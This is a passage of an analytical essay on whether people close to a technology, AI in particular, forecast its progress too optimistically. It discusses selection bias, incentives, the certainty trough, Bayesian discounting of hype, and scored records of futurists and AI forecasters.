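The participants were estimating existing facts and had nothing to gain from any answer, so the experiment isn't direct evidence about hope or hype. McKenzie and colleagues cite a similar result for real forecasts. Professionals predicting exchange rates made better point predictions than well-informed amateurs, but their 90% ranges were no more reliable. They also describe a manufacturer that asked its marketing staff for a range of likely sales before building a factory. The range was too narrow, and the factory couldn't meet demand.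 The Segway's makers had the opposite problem, with a factory that could produce more than people wanted to buy.

Few studies test both whether the people closest to a technology are more hopeful and whether they are more accurate.

| Study | Closer group | Compared with | More hopeful? | More accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tichy | Self-rated top experts | Less expert respondents | Yes | Not tested |
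| Grace, corrected AI data | AGI researchers | Other AI researchers | Probably | Not tested |
| Wind power survey of 2015 | Leading experts | Other specialists | Yes | Yes, for offshore wind |
| Meng and colleagues | Energy specialists | Formulas | Mostly less | Less |
| McKenzie and colleagues | People who know the subject | People who don't | Not tested | Better guesses, similar overconfidence |

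### Do optimists choose the field?

Experts may be optimistic about a technology because optimists are more likely to enter the field. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that people who already expect rapid progress in AI are more likely to go into it, and that those who expect human-level AI soon are more likely to work on AGI.

Suppose 1,000 students are equally well informed about AI. Half think human-level AI is 20 years away, and half think it is 60 years away. If 10% of the first group and 2% of the second enter the field, it will consist of 50 optimists and 10 pessimists. A survey of the field would give an average of about 27 years, compared with 40 for all the students, even if everyone answered honestly and those who entered the field had learned nothing new.

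AI Impacts found that AGI researchers' typical forecasts were about two decades earlier than those of other AI researchers, whose forecasts were several decades earlier than everyone else's. It treats these gaps as a probable upper limit on the bias and concludes that published forecasts are probably decades too early. It acknowledges that knowledge could explain the gaps equally well, because people who work on a problem may have good reasons to think it is nearly solved.

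The upper limit also depends on the less hopeful groups being roughly right on average, and they may not be. Selection can make a field more hopeful than other people without making it too hopeful. Wind power specialists presumably chose their careers partly because they believed in wind, yet costs fell faster than they expected. A direct test would ask students to forecast dates before they choose a field and again some years later. If those who went into AI were already more hopeful at the start, selection would explain at least part of the gap. If they became more hopeful only after they joined, the cause would have to be something they learned there or the influence of their colleagues.

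### Promises, prices and ridicule

Insiders may also be optimistic because they gain financially from it. A laboratory that promises results in five years will probably find it easier to raise money than one that promises them in thirty. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), an American report on how governments should run such forecasts, advises asking who would gain most from a predicted technology and who would lose. Tichy's finding that business experts were the most optimistic fits this explanation but is not conclusive, since university researchers also need grants, and optimistic people may be more likely to go into business.

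Delphi surveys can help separate what people believe from what they say to win support. Respondents normally answer anonymously, so no one can win a contract by naming an early date, and any optimism they express is probably sincere. But Japan's government uses its surveys to plan research, so a whole field might still benefit from making its work sound important and close to success.

A financial stake doesn't always make people more optimistic either, and a company already selling a product has different reasons to shade its forecasts than a start-up still promising one. In the wind survey by Wiser and colleagues, equipment manufacturers were more cautious than other respondents about the next few years, especially for offshore turbines fixed to the seabed. They may have known more about the practical difficulties. They may also have been reluctant to tell customers that turbines would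 soon be much cheaper, since customers who believe that will wait or bargain harder.

Worry about their reputation can also make experts pessimistic. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they forecast an 80% fall in cost over ten years, even though solar power had already achieved one. This would explain why specialists with reason to promote solar power were too cautious about it. But this is Gambhir's opinion, and a simpler explanation is that the experts, like the formulas, extrapolated from a period when costs fell more slowly.

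### Do the people who know the details have more doubts?

Detailed knowledge should make people more cautious if it shows them what can go wrong. Hyman Rickover, for example, had learned what can go wrong from building reactors, as his 1953 memo on them shows. But people who know a project's details don't always use them when they make forecasts.

In 1994 the psychologists Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross published experiments on how people predict when they will finish a task. In one, students writing a thesis expected on average to need about 34 days and took about 56. People underestimated how long their own tasks would take but not how long other people's would, although they knew far more about their own. The students had concentrated on their plans and given too little weight to how earlier projects had gone. The study measures error and shows that involvement alone can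 make people too optimistic about timing. But a thesis is a much smaller project than a reactor or a thinking machine, and the deadline was the students' own.

Donald MacKenzie's certainty trough describes a more complicated relationship between closeness and doubt. In the 1980s, for his book *Inventing Accuracy* (MacKenzie 1990), he interviewed people who had worked on the guidance systems of nuclear missiles. The engineers who built and tested the systems doubted the official accuracy figures because they knew how many assumptions lay behind them. People who managed the missile programmes or relied on them had fewer doubts. The greatest doubt came from outsiders, including supporters of rival weapons such as bombers.

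*The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie, 1998) graphs people's uncertainty about a technology against their distance from it. Uncertainty is fairly high among those closest to the technology, lowest among committed users and sponsors, and higher again among people further away. The graph is a schematic summary of several pieces of research and has no numbers. It describes how sure people are about a technology that already exists, not when they expect a new one to arrive. It also can't show who was right. Nobody had fired the missiles in this research along the routes they would take in a war, so even the engineers' doubts remained untested.

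The survey results only partly fit the trough. The cautious wind turbine manufacturers fit it, and so do Tichy's business experts if they were mostly sponsors and managers. But AGI researchers appear to be more hopeful than other AI researchers, although by this account they should doubt at least as much because they are makers. Surveys rarely ask whether a respondent builds a technology, sells it or pays for it. A self-rated expert in business could do any of these, so there could be a trough even where a Delphi survey found that optimism rose steadily with expertise.

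Myanna Lahsen, an anthropologist, challenged the idea in a 2005 study of the scientists who build climate models, which are computer programs that simulate the atmosphere and oceans. She interviewed and observed them and the atmospheric scientists they worked with. She found it hard to separate makers from users, because people in many places build different parts of a model. For example, someone who writes the code for clouds may only be a user of the code for ocean currents, and have to take it on trust.

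Lahsen also found that modellers were sometimes less able than some users to see their models' shortcomings. This challenges a common reading of MacKenzie's graph, that the people who make something are the best judges of its faults. Makers have the most information, but after years of work on a model they may come to confuse its behaviour with the real climate's. Users who regularly compare its output with measurements may notice mismatches sooner.

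Another climate scientist, Katharine Hayhoe, told The Christian Science Monitor in *Behind the climate hype* that "the more you know about models, the less you trust them". Her remark and Lahsen's finding can both be true, since a person may distrust models in general and still miss a particular fault in their own. Scientists can compare a climate model's output with past weather, but there is no such check for a technology that doesn't exist yet, so its makers could miss its faults for much longer.

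## From past hype to claims about the present

When a technology doesn't exist yet, nobody can test it for faults, but anyone can look up what happened to similar promises. That suggests an argument for discounting what insiders now say about AI:

1. Insiders have often said that their technology would define an era.
2. Few of them were right.
3. The people making such claims about AI resemble the people who made the earlier ones.
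4. Their claims therefore deserve little weight.

The essayist Freddie deBoer comes close to this version. In *The Rage of the AI Guy*, he says that people have always believed they live on the edge of a great rupture, and that everyone who predicted the end times was wrong. Today's believers answer that they are smarter than their predecessors, but deBoer says the predecessors thought so too. In *The Temporal Copernican Principle* (2024), he calls the belief that we live at a special time "an extraordinary claim requiring extraordinary evidence". He accuses "every tech company CEO" of holding this belief, but also several journalists and economists, so his complaint is more about the belief than about insiders.

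The philosopher William MacAskill makes the most careful version of the argument in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (MacAskill, 2019). He asks whether a person trying to do good can achieve more now, with the same money or effort, than at any other time. He suspects that people who answer yes are biased, partly because "People have a poor track record of assessing the importance of historical developments." His examples include nuclear power, trains, bicycles and the manure of carriage horses.

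In these examples, people exaggerated a danger, and most of those who feared trains and bicycles weren't building them. This is evidence that the public overreacts to new things, rather than that insiders overrate their own work. MacAskill admits in a footnote that the examples are only anecdotes and asks for someone to study how often people overreact or underreact.

*Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill 2020), the later book chapter, leaves those examples out of the same passage and adds Li Si, an adviser to the Chinese state of Qin more than two thousand years ago. Li Si urged his ruler to conquer the rival states because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". MacAskill offers him as someone who overrated his own time, but Li Si had a point, since Qin did unify China and emperors ruled there, with interruptions, until 1912.

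MacAskill also has an argument that goes beyond the anecdotes. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards is extremely unlikely, but nobody who sees one doubts their eyes. If the cards come out in perfect order, people suspect that nobody shuffled them, because that would explain the result so well. Bias would similarly explain why people think their own time is the most important. He concludes that the evidence for thinking so is "almost certainly a false positive".

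### How much a bad record should count

Bayes' rule, which combines a starting probability with new evidence, can show how far a bad record should lower someone's trust. As an invented example, suppose that 2% of new technologies are decisive, meaning that they define an era. Suppose also that insiders call a technology decisive 80% of the time when it is, and 20% of the time when it isn't.

Out of 1,000 technologies, 20 are decisive, and insiders say so about 16 of them. They also wrongly call 196 of the other 980 decisive. That makes 212 claims, 16 of them true, so the chance that a given claim is true is about 7.5%. As a formula:

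P(decisive | claim) = (0.02 × 0.8) / (0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.2) ≈ 0.075

The answer depends heavily on the false-alarm rate, which is how often insiders call an ordinary technology decisive.

| False-alarm rate | True claims | False claims | Chance that a claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| 20% | 16 | 196 | 7.5% |
| 60% | 16 | 588 | 2.6% |
| 80% | 16 | 784 | 2% |

At a false-alarm rate of 20%, more than nine in ten claims are false. Yet a claim by insiders still raises the probability almost fourfold, from 2% to 7.5%. If they make no such claim, it falls to about 0.5%. So insiders' claims can be informative even if few insiders were right.

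A poor record weakens a claim but doesn't refute it. At a false-alarm rate of 80%, insiders praise ordinary technologies as often as decisive ones, so a listener learns nothing from their praise and should keep the estimate at 2%. Praise would be evidence against a technology only if insiders praised ordinary technologies more often than decisive ones, which might happen if people with weak products boasted more.

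A second insider who reached the same view independently, with the same error rates, would raise the probability from 7.5% to about 25%. But insiders in one field read the same papers and often own shares in the same companies, and optimists may be more likely to join the field. Agreement among a hundred AI executives may therefore be little more evidence than the opinion of one.

### Famous failures

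Nobody has measured the real false-alarm rate. To measure it, a researcher would have to choose technologies without knowing how they turned out, then look up what their insiders said at the time. People usually start from failures instead, such as the Segway, which comes up in discussions of hype because it failed so publicly.

A list of failures leaves out two groups. The first is ordinary technologies whose makers never promised a new era, such as the better pumps, paints and dishwashers that thousands of companies have sold. Leaving these out makes the false-alarm rate look too high. The second is successes such as electricity, computers and the internet. Inventors, companies and investors expected great things of these too, as John Doerr did of the internet.

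The premise that today's insiders resemble past ones is also hard to make precise. The head of an AI laboratory has something in common with both Lewis Strauss, a promoter, and Herbert Simon, a builder. Readers may need to discount the claims of an AI company's chief executive and its engineers by different amounts, as with the claims of Strauss and the more cautious reactor builders.

### Choosing what to compare with

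The 2% starting probability depends on which technologies count as comparable. Among all new technologies, 2% may be too high. Among technologies that already have many users and are improving quickly, perhaps 20% prove decisive, and the same claim from the same insiders would then raise the probability to 50%.

The debate about special times shows how much this choice can change the answer. DeBoer divides a 100-year life by 300,000 years of human existence and gets 0.33% (it should be 0.033%). *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism* (Alexander, 2024) replies that this calculation would make sense for asteroid strikes, which are as likely in one century as in another. But inventions depend on people, and about 7% of everyone who has ever lived is alive now. Inventions depend even more on earlier inventions. Alexander roughly estimates that 15% of all technological progress, measured in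 proportional terms, has happened in deBoer's lifetime.

Alexander then counts two past changes as large as the one he has in mind, the agricultural and industrial revolutions. If such changes occur in proportion to technological progress, the chance of one in a lifetime is about 30%. I would not rely on that number, because two events are very little evidence for a rate, but deBoer's 0.03% assumes that a century of the Stone Age was as likely to produce nuclear weapons as the twentieth century.

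MacAskill starts much lower than either of them. In the 2019 post he puts the chance that this is the most influential century at 1 in 100,000 before looking at any evidence. He then supposes that people living at the most influential time would certainly see signs of it, and that people living at any other time would have a 1% chance of seeing such signs. Seeing them raises the probability only to about 1 in 1,000.

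The philosopher Toby Ord objected in the comments that the conclusion depends mostly on the starting probability. Events that can happen only once, such as human extinction, are more likely to come early than late. Ord's method gives a starting probability of about 1 in 2,000 if one counts the centuries since our species appeared, and 2.5% or 5% if one counts people. MacAskill's evidence would raise a starting probability of 5% to 84%. That figure is only an illustration, because the two men were discussing slightly different events, but whether the same evidence leads to near-dismissal or near-conviction depends on the starting probability.

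MacAskill replied, correctly, that the result of Ord's method depends on when one starts counting. If one started at the industrial revolution, two or three centuries ago, the method would give a chance of between a fifth and a quarter.

MacAskill's false-alarm rate doesn't carry over to claims about a single technology either. He thinks the start of the industrial revolution, among other past moments, would have looked decisive. Under his definition it was probably a false alarm, because only one time can be the most influential. But someone who said in 1800 that steam would change how most people live was right.

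### Confident dismissal

Experts have also been too sure that a technology was impossible or far off. Luke Muehlhauser gives three examples in *Overconfident Pessimism*. Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in 1933, nine years before the first reactor. The mathematician George Polya thought nobody could ever build a machine that reasoned about probabilities, but Muehlhauser dates the breakthrough in that field to 34 years later. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that people wouldn't fly for fifty years, and the brothers flew two years later.

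Wright was pessimistic about a machine he was building himself. Muehlhauser suggests that Wright couldn't see how to solve the problem and mistook his ignorance for evidence that flight was far away. Muehlhauser noticed something similar in computer scientists he talked to, who agreed that the future is very hard to predict and then said confidently that some technology was more than fifty years off. Someone who knows little about when a technology will arrive should allow for early dates as well as late ones.

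Muehlhauser chose these examples because the experts were wrong, so they have the same weakness as a list of failed promises. A commenter pointed out that five years before the first moon landing, it did look only a few years away. Scientists who dismiss perpetual motion machines are right every time. Muehlhauser withdrew his claim that the computer scientists were overconfident, because he didn't know how their other predictions had turned out.

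Confident dismissal of AI is still common. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* (2026), the programmer Dan Luu checked the forecasts of one of AI's most widely cited critics. In November 2024 Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said the big technology firms were pushing AI because they no longer knew how to grow. Meta's revenue rose 22% in 2025. In January 2026 Zitron said that AI models were basically the same as a year earlier, two months after DeepSeek reported its near-perfect score on the Putnam mathematics contest. Luu has a low opinion of famous futurists' reasoning, and considers Zitron's no worse than their average.

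Judging people only by how often they are right makes those who dismiss everything look better than they should. In the invented example, someone who dismissed all 1,000 technologies would be right 98% of the time but would miss every one that mattered.

In *Futurism's Track Record*, Muehlhauser's impression is that educated opinion nearly always underestimates what will become technically possible. He thinks futurists judge this better but tend to name dates that are too early, and are poor at predicting social effects or which products people will buy. These are only impressions, and he asks for a systematic study. They fit the Segway, which worked but didn't sell, and early AI, whose founders' predictions were decades too early.

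### Forecasts decades ahead

Perhaps nobody can say anything useful about the distant future. If so, insiders' long-range claims are worthless whatever their motives. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for evidence on forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found that we can learn surprisingly little from past forecasting exercises.

Many forecasts were too vague to score. In 1964, forecasters expected a central data store "with wide access" to be in use between 1971 and 1991. The internet grew throughout that period, so the forecast's accuracy depends on whether "wide access" means thousands of people or billions. Even precise forecasts can be hard to check. When researchers tried to score a 1967 forecast of how many Americans would be 14 or older in 2000, their two sources disagreed substantially.

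Forecasters also rarely said how sure they were, and hardly anyone recorded what a simple method, such as extending a trend, would have predicted at the time. Often nobody planned to check the results, so forecasters had little reason to try hard. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's studies of political forecasts avoid most of these problems, but the forecasts in his 2005 results mostly covered five years or less. Accuracy fell towards chance over that period, though by less than Muehlhauser had assumed from the usual descriptions of the finding.

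This is as awkward for sceptics as for enthusiasts. If nobody can score most old forecasts, nobody knows that most of them failed.

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a military strategist, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, with a famous list of 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by that year. Richard Albright later asked eight experts from industry and universities to rate each forecast on a five-point scale (Muehlhauser 2017). Their average ratings suggest that about 45% had come true. The highest-rated forecasts were cheap worldwide communication and the pervasive use of computers in business. The lowest-rated included human hibernation for months or years and mining with nuclear explosives.

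Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on the list of 100 innovations. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected 90–95 of the innovations to arrive, which would make them hugely overconfident. He supports this reading with a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, to which they gave odds as high as five to one in favour, or 83%, so they must have thought the innovations on the first list were more than 83% likely. They were also over-optimistic, because every forecast was that something would arrive.

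### The same futurist scored at 86% and at 7%

It is less clear whether 45% is a bad score. Holden Karnofsky (2022), in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, thinks it shows that Kahn and Wiener were overconfident but still able to make interesting predictions with a reasonable chance of coming true. Karnofsky was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy and had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history. Critics often answered that people are hopeless at predicting the distant future, so he had an interest in showing otherwise.

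Karnofsky wanted forecasters who weren't famous for being right, so he chose the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. The firm Arb Research searched about a third of their non-fiction and scored the predictions it found. Karnofsky looked at the predictions that reached at least 30 years ahead. Asimov and Clarke were right about half the time, and Heinlein about 35% of the time. In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars by 2014, but he wrongly expected land vehicles to hover a foot or two off the ground.

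Luu's verdict the same year was much harsher. He started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found that every one he assessed had a poor record. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3% of his predictions right in the part of a 1997 book that Luu read, and the business futurist Patrick Dixon got 10% right.

Karnofsky and Luu mostly judged different people, but both discuss Ray Kurzweil, who has made well over a hundred predictions about technology.

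| Predictions by Kurzweil | Source of the score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia's list | Claim repeated by his admirers | 86% right |
| The same list | Luu | 7% right |
| Made in 1999 about 2009 | 2013 project, cited by Karnofsky | About as many right as wrong |
| Made in 1999 about 2019 | 2020 follow-up, cited by Karnofsky | Wrong outnumbered right by almost three to one |

The first two scores are for the same predictions, so the whole gap between 86% and 7% comes from grading. The projects Karnofsky cites counted "weakly true" predictions as hits. Luu also examined the reasoning, and complains that Kurzweil rounds facts up to fit his theory. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, when the true figure was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide.

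Graders also disagree about Karnofsky's writers. In 1949 Heinlein said that space travel would come much sooner than fifty years. The first satellite went up eight years later, but Arb marked him wrong because the passage was about ordinary people retiring to the moon. Arb first marked him right for predicting that an "electronic brain" would control all aircraft, then changed the grade to ambiguous when a reader objected.

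Karnofsky and Luu also ask different questions. Karnofsky wants to know whether thoughtful people can make bold predictions that are sometimes right, and by that standard getting half of them right is good. Luu wants to know which methods of prediction deserve trust, and a futurist who is right for the wrong reasons doesn't help answer that. Both could accept that Kurzweil foresaw some changes but expected them far too soon.

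Neither study has a proper baseline, and both samples may be biased. A commenter on Karnofsky's essay suggested that writers whose predictions turned out wrong might never have become classics. Luu chose his more successful forecasters from memory, which he admits could bias the comparison.

Those successful forecasters matter here because several were insiders. Luu credits Bill Gates and other early Microsoft leaders with "uncanny accuracy" about how computing would develop, and scores Steve Yegge, an engineer who worked at Amazon and Google, at 50%. Luu thinks they did well because they knew their field in depth and learned from past mistakes, while the futurists applied one or two big ideas to subjects they barely understood. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100%, but mostly by betting against other people's rash predictions.

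If Luu is right, futurism's bad reputation is mostly due to generalists and shouldn't count against specialists. His sample is too small and hand-picked to settle that, but it is a reason not to treat Kurzweil's failures as evidence about engineers.

### Why Matthews stopped dismissing AI forecasters

The journalist Dylan Matthews once dismissed predictions about AI. In 2015 he went to a conference of effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good, and found many of them worried about a technology that didn't exist. He wrote in Vox that this worry was distracting them from poverty and animal welfare. In *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026), he explains why he changed his mind and says it is "extremely, extremely obvious that I was wrong".

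Matthews had relied on two rules of thumb. He assumed that if AI were going to be so important, mainstream computer scientists, banks and insurers would be preparing for it. He also distrusted any argument that needed several leaps of imagination. He now thinks that these groups are worse at prediction than he believed, or less interested in it, and that speculative reasoning worked "shockingly well in this case".

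Matthews also trusts that community more, partly because of its recent forecasts. Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford predicted AI's progress in 2025 very accurately, and their main error was expecting too little revenue. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026. Matthews puts the likely figure at $650–700 billion.

Matthews isn't a neutral judge, since he now works for Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which has long funded work on AI risk. Only some of the people he met in 2015 were insiders. Chris Olah was working on AI at Google, but Amanda Askell was a philosophy student and Buck Shlegeris was a software engineer at PayPal, so the group's success is partly that of well-informed outsiders.

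In a published reply, *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, henryaj accepts that the forecasters were right but argues that they may have helped cause what they feared. Some of them developed training methods that made language models useful, and others showed that larger models would reliably perform better, which made huge investments less risky. henryaj admits that all this might have happened anyway. This is a serious criticism of the forecasters' actions, but it gives no reason to doubt their next forecast.

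A better reply to Matthews is that he picked this community after it turned out to be right. Suppose forty small groups in 2015 each predicted a different revolution, and each had a 5% chance of being right. Two would probably look prescient today even if none had any special insight. Matthews himself mentions the Extropians, whose forecasts went badly wrong.

Selection explains the later forecasts less well, because Cotra, Wildeford and Aschenbrenner made theirs when the community was already known for its views on AI. But Matthews chose which members to mention, and all three forecast a year or two ahead. Being right about next year's models and spending is only modest evidence about how AI will change the economy over twenty years.

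Matthews seems to accept this. He still reacts with "extreme skepticism" to predictions that the economy will grow by 30% a year, but in 2015 he would have dismissed them outright. The difference matters because, under Bayes' rule, enough good evidence can persuade someone who initially gives a claim a 2% chance, but no evidence can persuade someone who gives it zero.
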